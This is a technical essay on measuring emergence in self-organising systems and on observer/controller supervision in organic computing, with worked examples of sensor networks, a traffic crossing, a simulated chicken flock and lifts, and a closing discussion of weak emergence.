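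Changing the definition doesn't remove the dependence on scale. In an example from Gershenson and Fernández, the string 10101010 has maximum information when read digit by digit, because ones and zeros are equally common, but none when read in pairs, because it is then the same symbol four times. They also cite the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who observed that one can describe any dynamical system as self-organising by calling the states it tends towards "organised". They accept that self-organisation depends partly on the observer's purpose, but don't conclude that it is purely subjective.

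### Whether the whole predicts more than its parts

The measures so far concern order or change. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, ask whether some property of the whole helps to predict the future in a way that the separate parts do not. Their method uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let V be a property of the whole, such as the centre of a flock, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the parts. Then

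Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V later).

If Ψ is above zero, the property is causally emergent. For example, three lamps might switch on and off at random every second, except that the number of lit lamps always stays odd or always stays even, depending on how it started. Knowing whether the number is odd now gives 1 bit of information about whether it will be odd later, while knowing the state of one lamp gives none. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, even though each lamp by itself behaves like a fair coin.

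Researchers call information synergistic if it is available only from several parts together, redundant if each of several parts provides it, and unique if only one part provides it. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of Team Dynamics in Football Matches* (2025) uses this framework to study teams.

Two further quantities concern the effect of the whole on its parts. Δ measures whether V helps to predict some part's future better than the parts do individually, and a positive value indicates what Rosas and colleagues call downward causation. Γ is the largest amount of information that V gives about the future of any one part. They call it causal decoupling when Γ is zero and Ψ is positive, which means that the whole predicts its own future but not that of any single part, as with the lamps.

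When the data come from observation alone, Rosas and colleagues use "causal" to mean predictive ability, so a positive Ψ doesn't show that a controller could change the future by acting on V. A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence either, because the indicators are only sufficient conditions, as the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) notes.

Negative values are common in large systems because the formula subtracts shared information more than once. Suppose ten birds always fly in the same direction, east or west, and V is that direction. V gives 1 bit about its own future, but so does each bird, and Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct this by adding the repeated information back. Their first correction is

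Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1)R,

where n is the number of parts and R is the information that all of them share. For the ten birds, this gives −9 + 9 = 0. If V also contained 1 bit that was available only from the birds together, Ψ would be 2 − 10 = −8 and Ψ₁ would be 1, so the correction recovers exactly the bit that the original formula missed. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups, at the price of more computation.

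Sas and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated birds, with 20 runs at each of three strengths of the rule that keeps birds apart. The birds circle rigidly without that rule and move almost at random when it is strong. The researchers report that the corrected measures detected emergence in both simulated flocking and real data.

The correction depends on which of several competing methods is used to calculate R. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any single part provides. This is quick to compute, and they cite evidence that it behaves much like the alternatives in systems with normally distributed variables, but it can fail in other systems. Suppose two parts each hold a different, unchanging bit, and V consists of both. The parts have no shared or synergistic information, so Ψ is correctly 2 − 2 = 0. But each part provides 1 bit, so this method sets R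 to 1, and the corrected value is 1. A correction meant to keep the measure from missing emergence can therefore make it indicate emergence where there is none.

Erik Hoel's approach compares descriptions of a system at different scales. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), it calculates the effective information at each scale and defines causal emergence as the amount by which the coarse description's effective information exceeds the detailed one's. Effective information is high if each state leads with certainty to its own next state. Suppose a machine has four states, where each of the first three leads at random to any of those three and the fourth always leads to itself. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. Treating the first three as a single state makes the machine fully predictable and raises the figure to 1 bit. The review notes that the engineer has to choose how to group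 the states beforehand, which is hard in large systems. Rosas and colleagues' definition needs no such grouping, although anyone computing Ψ still has to propose a V. Hoel's *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) introduces a theory for identifying which scales of a system, such as a computer's circuits, machine code or operating system, contribute irreducibly to its causal workings.

Entropy has a practical advantage for daily supervision because it can be computed from a single snapshot. Ψ needs a long record or many repeated runs because it concerns predictions over time. Engineers could use Ψ during development to decide which collective properties are worth monitoring, and then monitor those with a simpler measure.

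### Choosing and validating a measure

No measure here suits every system, so the designer has to match one to the pattern in question and then try to prove it wrong. A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Describe the pattern by its consequences, and collect examples of wanted, harmful and harmless situations. Include some that look alike but have different consequences.
2. Choose the simplest measure that separates them. A count or an entropy may be enough for crowding. Lanes require combined attributes, and a departure from normal operation calls for a divergence. Ψ and its corrections are for cases where the question is what the whole predicts.
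3. Look for situations that have the same value but need different responses, like the single crowd and the two groups at opposite walls. If they can occur in practice, add another indicator.
4. Halve and double the bins and the observation periods. If the ranking of situations changes, the settings are producing the result. Check the amount of data too. Gershenson and Fernández show that the normalised information of a 32-bit string falls from 0.90 to 0.19 when they read it in groups of eight bits, largely because only four groups remain. For a random string of about a million bits, it stays above 0.999.
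5. Work out what chance alone would produce. If someone colours nine balls by tossing a coin for each, E averages about 0.09, and in about 4 per cent of cases it is 0.497 or more.
6. Check where the order comes from. Repeat the runs without outside commands, and then with the interactions between the parts switched off. If the pattern survives the second change, it isn't emergent.
7. Set the alarm threshold on one group of runs and test it on others. Record how long before a loss of utility the alarm comes, how often it fails to come and how often it is false, and compare these results with those of a plain count. Repeat the test whenever the parts or their rules change.

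## Building the observer and the controller

An alarm threshold is useful only if some part of the system collects the measurements, compares them with the threshold and responds. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) proposed a general design for doing this. In his thesis, Richter describes the components as a framework that engineers have to adapt to each application.

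Suppose 200 battery-powered sensors monitor a forest for fire. Every ten minutes, each one measures the temperature and passes the reading by radio to a neighbour nearer the gateway, which connects the network to the fire service. A reading takes five transmissions on average to reach the gateway. Every sensor follows the same rule of using the neighbour with the strongest signal, so a few well-placed sensors relay most of the readings and their batteries run down first. When one dies, its traffic moves to the next-best relays and drains them faster. This chain of failures is an unwanted emergent pattern.

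### One cycle

The observer processes the data in six steps:

1. The monitor samples the working system. Every hour it collects each sensor's battery level and number of relayed messages, and one figure for the whole network, the share of readings that reach the gateway.
2. The log file stores every sample, so that later steps can use the system's history.
3. The pre-processor selects the relevant data and derives new attributes from them. If a relay's battery was at 44 per cent yesterday and is at 40 per cent today, it is losing four points a day.
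4. The data analyser computes indicators for the whole system, such as an emergence value. Here it finds that ten sensors relay half of all messages.
5. The predictor estimates what will happen next. At four points a day, the relay will be empty in ten days.
6. The aggregator smooths out noise and passes the fingerprint, with current and earlier values, to the controller.

Richter mentions two simple forecasts to judge a predictor against. One is that nothing changes, so the relay will still be at 40 per cent tomorrow. The other is that the last change repeats, which gives 36 per cent. A more elaborate predictor is worth its computing time only if it beats both.

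The controller has a rule map, which pairs situations with actions and gives each pair a fitness, which measures how well the action has worked in that situation. For example, two rules might apply when ten sensors relay more than 40 per cent of the messages. One wakes five spare sensors and has a fitness of 0.6. The other makes all sensors consider a neighbour's battery level as well as its signal, and has a fitness of 0.8. The action selector chooses the second. Later, the performance evaluation compares the result with the user's goal, such as receiving 95 per cent of readings, and corrects the rule's fitness. If no rule fits the situation, the adaptation module creates one, preferably testing it in a simulation first.

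A controller can consist of just a rule map and an action selector, but Richter notes that such a controller could not adapt by itself to new surroundings or a new goal. A learning controller may find new ways to use the settings of the working system that the designer lets it change, but it can't give itself access to others.

### Choosing what to watch

Observing everything is usually impossible. Richter notes that there may be too few sensors, too little bandwidth, too little computing power at the observer, or too little energy to collect the data. In the forest, relaying reports about battery levels drains the batteries that the reports are meant to protect.

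The controller therefore uses a component called the model of observation to set what the observer monitors. It can change the level of detail, the part of the system observed, the sampling frequency, and the methods of analysis and prediction. For example, all 200 sensors might normally report once a day. When traffic starts to concentrate, the controller switches the 20 sensors around the busiest relays to hourly reports. This produces 660 reports a day, compared with 4,800 if every sensor reported hourly.

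In *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer give a cold start as another occasion to change the model of observation. Focusing observation in this way leaves the controller with less information about everything else. If a second cluster of relays begins to fail at the other end of the forest, the observer may have no data on it for up to a day. Having a few randomly chosen sensors report hourly at all times would reduce this risk while adding few reports.

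### Crediting an action with its result

An action's results take time to appear. After the sensors start taking battery levels into account, at least a day passes before the relay's daily loss shows any change. The controller therefore records the situation and its action at time t, and the observer measures the outcome at t + Δt. The evaluation uses this measurement to correct the rule's fitness.

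If Δt were an hour, the battery would still be at 40 per cent and a good rule would lose fitness. If it were a month, the weather and other sensor failures might have influenced the outcome more than the action did. Richter uses a fixed delay, which is awkward when actions work at different speeds. Waking spare sensors changes the traffic within minutes but affects the batteries only over days. A designer could instead set a separate delay for each action.

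Even with a suitable delay, the controller can record only that a change followed its action. Kantert and colleagues point out that the change may come from another system and that the controller may be unable to trace it. If the controller sometimes takes no action in a mild case, the designer can at least compare what happens with and without the action.

### Two rules for the supervisor

One design rule is that the working system must keep running if the observer and controller stop. Kantert and colleagues illustrate this with a heating system. In an ordinary control loop, a controller reads the room temperature and switches the heater, so the heating fails if the controller does. In the organic version, a simple controller inside the working system switches the heater, and the supervisor (the observer and controller) only adjusts that simple controller. Both receive the sensor values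 directly. If the supervisor fails, the room may be less comfortable, but the heating still works.

The forest network passes this test because the sensors still send their readings by the original rule, although the chain of dying relays may start again. A supervisor's commands can also remain in effect after it stops. If it tells 50 sensors to sleep for an hour and crashes before waking them, they may sleep indefinitely, so commands should expire automatically. The test covers only a supervisor that stops, and one that keeps sending bad commands requires separate protection, such as the result checker in the production cell.

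The other rule is that the controller should act only when necessary and with as little force as possible. Richter has it intervene when an indicator leaves its permitted range, and he wants it to guide the system without aborting and restarting it. Restarting the forest network would clear any bad routes, but it would also interrupt fire detection and erase the good routes the sensors had found. But a controller that waits for clear evidence and then acts gently takes longer to stop a pattern that is growing quickly.

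### Three levers

Richter names three general ways to influence a self-organising system, and says that others are imaginable.

The controller can change the local rules by which the parts make decisions, for example by adding battery levels to the sensors' rules. This is precise, but it requires access to every part's software.

The controller can also change the structure, meaning who is connected to whom or how many parts there are. It could forbid some sensors to use an overloaded relay, or wake spare ones. This works even on parts whose internal rules the controller can't alter, and it is also the usual response to an attack. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) reviews what controllers do in energy systems run by software agents. It found that they isolate compromised parts (which also changes the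 links), change the communication links or give a failed part's tasks to another.

Finally, the controller can change the environment and let the parts react. If the sensors are built to look for quiet radio channels, a transmitter that adds noise to a crowded channel will drive some sensors to other channels. The controller needs no access to the parts, but they must be able to sense the change, and everything else in the environment is exposed to it too. Richter adds that a controller never has complete control of the environment, and that it is often unclear where the system ends and the environment begins.

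These levers work while the system runs. Richter also mentions constructing the system so that the unwanted pattern can't develop. For example, mains power for the ten best-placed sensors would prevent the chain of failures without any supervisor, but the forest has no power line.

### Where to put the supervisor

An engineer can install one observer and controller for the whole system, one in every part, or both. The table compares these placements for the forest network. It assumes that each transmission takes one second, because the sensors save power by switching on their radios only once a second.

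| | Central: one supervisor at the gateway | Distributed: one in every sensor | Multi-level: one in every sensor and one at the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for one report from every sensor | 1,000 transmissions (200 × 5) | 200, since all neighbours hear the same broadcast | 200, plus summaries for the gateway |
| Delay between report and command | About 10 seconds, there and back | About 1 second | About 1 second for local decisions, 10 for network-wide ones |
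| Single point of failure | The supervisor at the gateway | None, though a faulty rule would be in every copy | The gateway, but only for network-wide decisions |
| Conflict between controllers | None | Neighbours may all make the same move at once | Local and central commands may contradict each other |

In large systems, the upper level has to work with less detail. Richter compares this with a company whose senior managers don't make low-level decisions. If a central controller sets each of the 200 sensors to one of two modes, it has 2²⁰⁰ combinations to choose from. If it only chooses a mode for each of ten groups and leaves the rest to local controllers, it has 1,024. The designer must also decide which level's commands take priority when they conflict.

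### Central and distributed control at a crossing

In *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures*, Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2008) tested two of these placements at a simulated crossing without traffic lights. One stream of cars drives north and the other east, and every car tries to get across as soon as possible. Without supervision, the cars block one another in the middle, in the worst case for the rest of the simulation.

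Both supervised versions gave priority to traffic that had waited longer. In the distributed version, each car had its own observer and controller, could detect only the adjacent cars, and stopped for one that had waited longer. The central supervisor added up the waiting times of the cars approaching in each stream and used the totals to decide which stream to stop.

When all the cars drove straight on, 3,821 crossed in 10,000 time steps under central control and 3,570 under distributed control, a 7 per cent advantage for central control. Cakar and colleagues then made the traffic more complicated in three separate tests. They let 10 to 40 per cent of the cars turn, made the same proportions stop temporarily, or added unsupervised oncoming traffic that did not cooperate. Distributed control did better in these tests, which surprised them because they had expected the central supervisor,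 with its wider view, to do at least as well.

They attribute the result to the central supervisor ranking whole streams of cars, which made it miss conflicts between individual cars turning inside the crossing. They designed it that way because a single controller with limited computing power can't direct every car once there are many. The experiment therefore compares coarse decisions with fine ones as much as one supervisor with many. A central supervisor with enough data and computing power could apply the same car-by-car rules and should then do about as well.

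The totals also look strangely low. At the stated average of four new cars per stream per time step, 80,000 cars would have arrived, so either the crossing was far over capacity or one of the article's numbers is wrong. The ranking might be different in lighter traffic.

The central supervisor needed 28.5 milliseconds to respond and the distributed ones 14.4, assuming each message took 2 milliseconds. But the distributed version exchanged 3.5 times as much data, 923 Kb per time step compared with 261. This is the reverse of the result for the forest network, because each car reached the central supervisor with one direct message but had to send a separate message to every neighbouring observer. Engineers therefore have to count the messages in their own network before assuming that either placement saves bandwidth. In *Decentralised control of wireless sensor networks*, Kho (2009) reports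 that one decentralised method, which let sensors choose their routes flexibly, improved performance but increased communication and computation by a factor of 100. Kho therefore favours fixed routes as networks grow.

In the central version, commands to the cars made up only 0.42 Kb of the 261 Kb sent. Almost all the traffic was observation, so a better model of observation would reduce it far more than shorter commands would.

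Cakar and colleagues concluded that the best design lies between the two. They proposed a multi-level version in which a central supervisor either sends commands to the cars or lets the local controllers decide, depending on how complicated the situation is. They did not test this version or specify when the supervisor should switch between commanding the cars and leaving decisions to the local controllers.

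### What each supervisor is allowed to know

Privacy can restrict an observer as much as bandwidth does. Frost and Nieße simulated a neighbourhood in which software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and together try to use as much of their own electricity as possible. An attacker makes one agent send false power values. Because households may not want to share their power values with a central observer, Frost and Nieße compared observers with different amounts of information.

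Wherever they were placed, observers could not reliably detect the attack from the sender and time of each message, even when they also had data on traffic volume and delay. Detection became satisfactory only when they could read the power values in the messages. Observers that each monitored a single agent did best, and grouping agents did not improve detection. Frost and Nieße therefore propose a multi-level observer, in which local observers read the messages and a central one monitors only the overall pattern of communication.

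They then compared two controllers, assuming that the observer had already identified the compromised agent. The central controller sent all agents a new list of connections that omitted the compromised agent. The distributed controller sent a warning to that agent's neighbours, which excluded it and passed the warning on to their own neighbours. The attack began at time step 20 and the controller acted from step 36. Both controllers returned the quality of the solution to its normal range. The distributed controller sometimes needed more messages than ever occurred in normal operation, because the warning had to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

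Excluding an agent leaves its work undone. The central controller can assign the excluded agent's solar panels to another agent, but Frost and Nieße note that a local controller often has too little information about the other agents to do so. They describe a multi-level controller that would combine quick local exclusion with central reassignment, but their experiments cover only the central and distributed controllers.

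### How failures show

Missing data often make a system look healthier than it is. Suppose four relays have battery levels of 80, 80, 80 and 4 per cent, an average of 61. When the weakest one dies and stops reporting, the average rises to 80, so the fingerprint should include how many parts reported. In the energy simulation, an observer that recorded only the length of the optimisation and the number of messages would not have detected the attack, because both stayed normal while the solution got worse.

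False data are harder to recognise than missing data. Kantert and colleagues describe an attacker who makes temperature sensors report very low values so that a room overheats. They suggest comparing the readings with the outside temperature and with past values, which the log file can supply.

A late intervention appears in the log as a correct action that begins after performance has fallen. The usual cause is a series of small delays. If the observer samples every hour and the aggregator averages the last six values, a steadily rising indicator reaches the controller about two and a half hours late. Making a decision, sending the command and waiting for the action to work add further delay. The predictor can make up for some of this delay, but if the pattern forms faster than the whole loop can respond, the designer needs a quicker local controller or a system in which the pattern can't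 form.

Overcontrol means acting again before the previous action has had time to work. For example, the controller diverts ten sensors from a busy relay, receives a report from before the change took effect, and diverts ten more. The relay is then idle and its neighbour is overloaded. In the log, this appears as several similar actions in response to one alarm, followed by an error in the opposite direction. To prevent this, Richter has the controller store its recent actions and wait for Δt.

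Oscillation, in which the error repeatedly changes direction, can occur even if every controller follows a sensible rule. Suppose 20 sensors use relay A and 10 use relay B, and each sensor's controller switches to the less busy relay. All 20 sensors on A move to B at the same moment, then all 30 move to A, and the whole group keeps moving back and forth. If each controller instead switched with a probability of one in four, about five sensors would leave A, and each relay would have about 15. Switching only when the difference in load is large also helps.

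Kantert and colleagues warn that systems coupled in this way can become unstable, depending on how quickly each one reacts, and give automated stock trading as an example. To find out whether coupling is the cause, an engineer can freeze one controller's settings and watch the others. If the instability stops, the controllers were reacting to one another. If it continues, the engineer should look for a delay within a single loop.

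## Breaking up a harmful collective pattern

Intervening too late or too forcefully can do more damage than not intervening. Richter measured this in a simulated flock of chickens, comparing hundreds of settings of one controller with an uncontrolled flock.

Chickens crowded together in cages sometimes peck a wounded bird to death, and Richter cites losses of up to half the animals. A joint project of Hannover's university and veterinary school simulated this behaviour and showed that very simple individual rules are enough to produce it. Richter rebuilt the program, added an observer and a controller, and treated the birds as stand-ins for technical agents such as cleaning robots. In *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms*, Mnif, Richter and colleagues (2007) had already applied the same architecture to unwanted collective behaviour.

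### How the clusters form

Forty birds move around a grid of 30 × 30 squares, one square per time step, and no two birds can share a square. An unhurt bird wanders at random until it notices, within 15 squares, either a wounded bird or a bird chasing one. It then joins the chase and starts pecking once it is next to the wounded bird. Because birds also follow other chasers, the chase spreads to birds that were too far away to notice the wounded bird. The birds form a cluster around almost every wounded bird, even though no rule requires it.

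A newly wounded bird has 70 to 80 units of energy. Each peck removes one unit. The bird regains one unit per step only while no bird is pecking it, and it has recovered when it reaches 100. A bird with 75 units therefore needs 25 undisturbed steps to recover, while eight attackers can kill it in ten steps.

The program replaces each dead bird, so the flock always has 40 birds, and it wounds another bird after each death or recovery. Richter lists an interval of 60 steps between wounds, but he also reports a death about every 30 steps in the uncontrolled flock, so the program must wound birds more often than every 60 steps.

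### What the observer can see

Richter limited the observer to data that a camera above the cage could supply. The observer records each bird's position and heading, and the number of deaths. A camera could also show which birds are wounded, but not how much energy they have left.

The observer uses these data to compute three relative emergence values, one each for horizontal position (e_x), vertical position (e_y) and heading (e_h). It passes these values to the controller, along with the number of deaths and the centre of the flock.

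Without control, e_x repeatedly rises from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more as the birds converge, stays high while they peck, and falls after the victim dies. The observer can therefore detect a cluster while it is forming. But the same three values can occur whether the wounded bird is still strong or nearly dead. Richter points out that the same intervention may have quite different effects in these two cases.

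### Why the controller makes noise

Of the three options, changing the local rules would be the most direct, but Richter ruled it out because the chickens' genes can't be changed. Changing the structure of the flock could mean wounding the birds that peck most, which would defeat the purpose. He thought extra feeding troughs or screens might distract the attackers, but did not test them.

He chose to change the environment by making noise at the centre of the flock. The birds can sense the noise, and each one still decides for itself where to run. Bright light or food might have worked similarly.

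The controller sets the duration and intensity of the noise, and more intense noise affects a larger area. Birds inside the area run to the quiet squares and ignore wounded birds for five more steps after leaving the area. A single burst is often too short for the wounded bird to recover fully, and the bird may also flee in the same direction as its attackers, which then find it again.

Noise also drains energy from every bird in the noisy area, and a burst that is too loud or too long can kill. Birds in the middle of a dense cluster can't escape until those at the edge have moved away, and the wounded bird is usually in the middle. Richter also wanted to keep interventions rare because frightened birds do not eat or grow, although his simulation leaves out feeding.

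### Deaths with and without control

About 336 birds died in 10,000 steps without control. The rate hardly changed in longer runs, with about 32,700 deaths in a million steps, so 10,000 steps give a fair baseline.

Richter then tested a controller with a single fixed rule. It makes noise whenever

(e_x ≥ t_x and e_y ≥ t_y) or e_h ≥ t_h,

where the three values of t are thresholds. He tried six values from 0.1 to 0.6 for each of the two position thresholds and kept the heading threshold at 0.3. He combined these with durations of 5, 10 and 15 steps and with six intensities from 0 to 50. This makes 648 settings, and he ran each of them with 20 random seeds (starting values for the random number generator). The 108 settings with an intensity of 0 make no noise at all, so 540 settings test an actual intervention.

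The best setting reduced deaths by 73 per cent, to 91. This setting triggers noise of duration 5 and intensity 50 when e_x and e_y are both at least 0.2, or when e_h is at least 0.3. The table gives the average number of deaths for different horizontal thresholds and intensities, with the vertical threshold at 0.2 and the duration at 5.

| Horizontal threshold t_x | Intensity 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
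|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 336 | 266 | 179 | 173 | 108 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 336 | 264 | 177 | 169 | 117 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 336 | 267 | 169 | 229 | 240 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 336 | 299 | 223 | 316 | 333 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 336 | 310 | 241 | 354 | 352 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 336 | 310 | 241 | 346 | 355 | 351 |

Six of the 30 noisy settings in the table did worse than no control. The worst, a threshold of 0.6 with an intensity of 40, led to about 355 deaths. At a threshold of 0.6, the noise probably starts too late. The cluster is usually already dense by then and the victim weak and trapped, so the noise can kill the bird it was meant to save. Quieter noise does less damage at that stage, which would explain why an intensity of 20 is best in the lower rows.

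The table also shows why engineers should tune the threshold and the intensity together. Suppose an engineer tunes them one at a time, starting with a threshold of 0.5. The best intensity at that threshold is 20, with 241 deaths. At an intensity of 20, the best threshold is 0.3, with 169 deaths. At a threshold of 0.3, the best intensity is still 20, so the search stops there and never reaches the setting with 91 deaths.

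A number lower than 91 may be possible. The best setting uses the shortest duration and the highest intensity that Richter tried, so a shorter or louder burst might do better. He did not vary the heading threshold or try other ways of combining the three conditions, and he says the rule is only the best of those he tested.

### How much the observer contributes

The best rule doesn't require a clear cluster. Its position thresholds are 0.2, and the uncontrolled flock starts each cycle at about 0.25, so such a flock would meet the position condition almost all the time. Even birds placed at random would have an average e_x of about 0.12, because 40 birds can't fill 30 columns evenly.

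Another setting had both position thresholds at 0.1, which a randomly scattered flock would exceed more often than not. With an intensity of 40, it still reduced deaths to 119. Frequent noise may therefore account for much of the benefit, regardless of what the observer measures. Richter's comparison with an uncontrolled flock cannot test this. A test would need a controller that makes the same noise at regular intervals without using any measurements of the flock.

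He counted interventions as well as deaths. In 10,000 steps, 166 birds died under a milder rule with position thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, a duration of 5 and an intensity of 20. This rule needed less than half as many interventions as a learning controller that made between 140 and 158 per 1,000 steps. That means fewer than about 80 per 1,000 steps, but each lasted five steps, so there could still be noise up to 40 per cent of the time.

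The death count includes birds killed by noise, so a controller can't improve its score by replacing one cause of death with another. But the total doesn't show how many birds each cause killed. It can also be low while some birds stay wounded for a long time without recovering. If the program wounds the next bird only after the previous one has died or recovered, prolonging an injury reduces the number of birds at risk. Counting recoveries would show whether this happened.

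The 20 runs may also be less independent than they seem. For the milder rule, Richter reports an average of 17 deaths in the first 1,000 steps with a standard error of zero, so every run must have had exactly 17. That would be surprising if the birds started from different random positions each time. The gap between 336 and 91 is much too large to be caused by the choice of random seeds, but small differences between settings are less reliable.

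### A simpler measure of crowding

Richter compared the entropy values with the density measure based on the most crowded of nine large squares, using learning controllers for the main comparison. The controller with the density measure did better at first, but the one with entropy lost fewer birds in the longer run. Both needed a similar number of interventions. He presents these results only as charts and concludes that his theoretical objections to entropy do not matter much for this flock.

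However, the comparison changes both the measure and the position of the noise. The noise comes from the centre of the whole flock when entropy is used, but from the centre of the cluster in the most crowded square when density is used. If two clusters formed at opposite walls, the entropy method would make noise in the empty space between them. If a single cluster lies across the border between squares, though, the centre of the whole flock may be the better target. The result therefore doesn't show whether entropy detects danger better or only benefited from a better-placed noise. Testing both measures with the same noise position would separate the two effects.

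Both measures also leave out the wounded bird's location, the most useful information the camera could provide. Richter acknowledges that a very simple controller might be enough here, one that makes a lot of noise when the flock becomes crowded and less if deaths increase.

### Lifts that bunch together

Richter also describes a simulation of a more practical problem. In an office building, several lifts can end up moving up and down together, which engineers call bunching. Each lift follows a sensible rule of stopping at the nearest call in its current direction and turning round only when nobody ahead needs it. A lift that falls behind finds more people waiting, so it stops more often and falls further behind. The lift behind it finds fewer people, because the delayed one has just collected them, so it catches up.

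Suppose three lifts each need three minutes for a round trip. If they are evenly spaced, one passes a given floor in a given direction every minute, and a person who arrives at a random time waits 30 seconds on average. If they travel together, they are in effect one large lift that passes every three minutes, and the average wait is 90 seconds.

Bunching is a pattern over time, so a snapshot can't reveal it reliably, because two lifts may pass the same floor by chance. The observer in the simulation used a measure based on earlier research on lifts, and the controller responded by hiding some calls from a delayed lift. The lift then passed the people who had made those calls, saved the time of stopping, and moved away from the lifts behind it. As with the chickens, the controller changed what the lifts could sense without changing their rules.

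Richter judged the lifts by the average waiting time of all passengers. He reports "significant improvements" but gives no waiting times, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An average can also hide the longer waits of people whom a lift passes without stopping. They wait only a little longer if another lift is close behind, but much longer if that lift is full. Engineers should therefore report the longest waits as well as the average.

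The tests covered only traffic between floors. Richter questions whether bunching is the right thing to measure in the morning rush, when most people start in the lobby. He also cites a comparison of several rules for assigning lifts. As the number of passengers rose, waiting times kept growing and the choice of rule stopped mattering, because no controller can make up for having too few lifts.

### Applying the method to another system

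The forest network from the previous section, in which overloaded relays run down their batteries one after another, can illustrate how an engineer would test an intervention:

1. Simulate the network without a controller until the pattern has occurred many times. Record how many sensors fail and how many readings reach the gateway. Keep the random seeds, so that each controlled run has an uncontrolled counterpart with the same starting conditions.
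2. Choose a lever that the real controller could use, such as waking spare sensors. Try it first while traffic is evenly spread, to find out what it costs when there is nothing to fix.
3. Vary the alarm threshold and the number of spare sensors together. If the best setting is at the edge of the tested range, extend the range. Then test the winner with new seeds, because the best of several hundred settings may owe part of its score to luck.
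4. Count the side effects separately. These include spare batteries that the controller has used up and readings lost while the routes change.
5. Compare the result with doing nothing and with waking the same number of sensors on a fixed schedule. If the schedule does equally well, the network doesn't need the observer for this task.

### What a toy simulation cannot show

The flock example shows that a supervisor working through the environment can suppress a harmful pattern, but can also make matters worse if its settings are wrong. The figure of 91 deaths, however, depends on numbers the programmers chose, such as the energy a bird loses to noise and the five steps for which it stays distracted. If noise did twice as much damage, a quieter setting would probably work best.

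The simulated birds also react to the thousandth burst of noise exactly as they did to the first. Live chickens might get used to the noise, and software agents that learn might find ways to circumvent an intervention. Even a million simulated steps can't show either effect, because the program doesn't model habituation or learning.

Richter expects his results to carry over to other groups of identical agents that communicate with one another. This is plausible for the method, but he would have to find the thresholds again for each system. The experiment also tests only the suppression of a known problem, because he knew beforehand which pattern was harmful, which attributes would reveal it and which intervention would disperse it.

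The experiments also don't cover equipment failures. Richter proposes, as future work, a test in which the controller orders noise of duration 7 and intensity 20, but a faulty loudspeaker produces only duration 2 and intensity 10.

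## Whether emergence survives being controlled

Richter's controller only had to suppress a known pattern. Organic computing is also supposed to leave the parts free to produce their own patterns while still guaranteeing an acceptable result. An obvious objection is that a system is no longer emergent once its designer can guarantee the outcome.

### Two arguments in one objection

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergence* associates weak emergence with unpredictable novelty and strong emergence with irreducible novelty, which the parts and their interactions don't fully account for. The objection works differently for each meaning.

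If emergence is defined as unpredictable novelty, a pattern that a designer guarantees isn't emergent, because the designer has predicted it.

If emergence means irreducible novelty, the argument against controlled emergence is about explanation. A designer can choose only the parts, their rules and some of their surroundings. Whatever she guarantees must follow from those choices, so it is reducible to them and isn't emergent.

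Both arguments are valid, so anyone defending controlled emergence has to reject a premise. Organic computing's engineers reject the definitions of emergence. Mnif and Müller-Schloer count self-organised order as emergence whether or not anyone expected it. Under that definition, engineers can constrain the outcome without prescribing how the system reaches it, as they do with the invariant in the production cell.

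This reply is a little too easy, because anyone can escape a contradiction by redefining one of its terms. It would be more convincing if an account of emergence from outside engineering were also compatible with guarantees.

### What weak emergence allows

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines a pattern as weakly emergent if someone can derive it from a system's local rules and external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The external conditions are the system's starting state and everything that later enters from outside.

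His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows and changes irregularly. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps in an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from some small patterns that have moved away.

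The same example shows that a guarantee and emergence can coexist. Each cell reacts only to its immediate neighbours, so life can spread by at most one cell per step. One can therefore guarantee, without running the system, that after 100 steps no living cell is more than 100 cells from the starting pattern. That limit isn't weakly emergent, because a short proof establishes it, but the pattern inside it still is. The production cell may combine the two in the same way. A proof covers the order of operations, but the division of tasks after a particular failure may become known only when the robots reach it.

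The objector is therefore right about any pattern the designer has proved without simulation, but not about the system's other behavior. A guarantee can also be statistical. Bedau notes that by watching many random starting grids, one can measure how often they soon produce a "glider", a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid. But it usually still takes a simulation to find out whether a given grid will produce one.

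The argument from explanation needs strong emergence. Bedau takes his example of strong emergence from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who holds that an emergent property influences the parts directly, not through their own activity. Bedau accepts that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He also found that its defenders kept citing the same papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them about 25 years old. Engineers lose nothing by giving up such a power, because organic computing does not need it.

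The argument from prediction requires emergent patterns to be unpredictable even in principle. Bedau concedes that weakly emergent patterns are predictable in this sense, since anyone with the rules and all the external conditions could simulate them. A defender of weak emergence therefore has to show that such patterns still deserve to be called emergent. Bedau argues that they do because the sciences of complexity study them. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain considers it insufficient that a pattern can be derived only by simulation, since a shapeless jumble could meet that condition. Berenstain adds that the system's large-scale states must be compressible, so that a description can be shorter than a full list of them. This requirement also brings the philosophers' notion of emergence closer to the engineers' measures of order.

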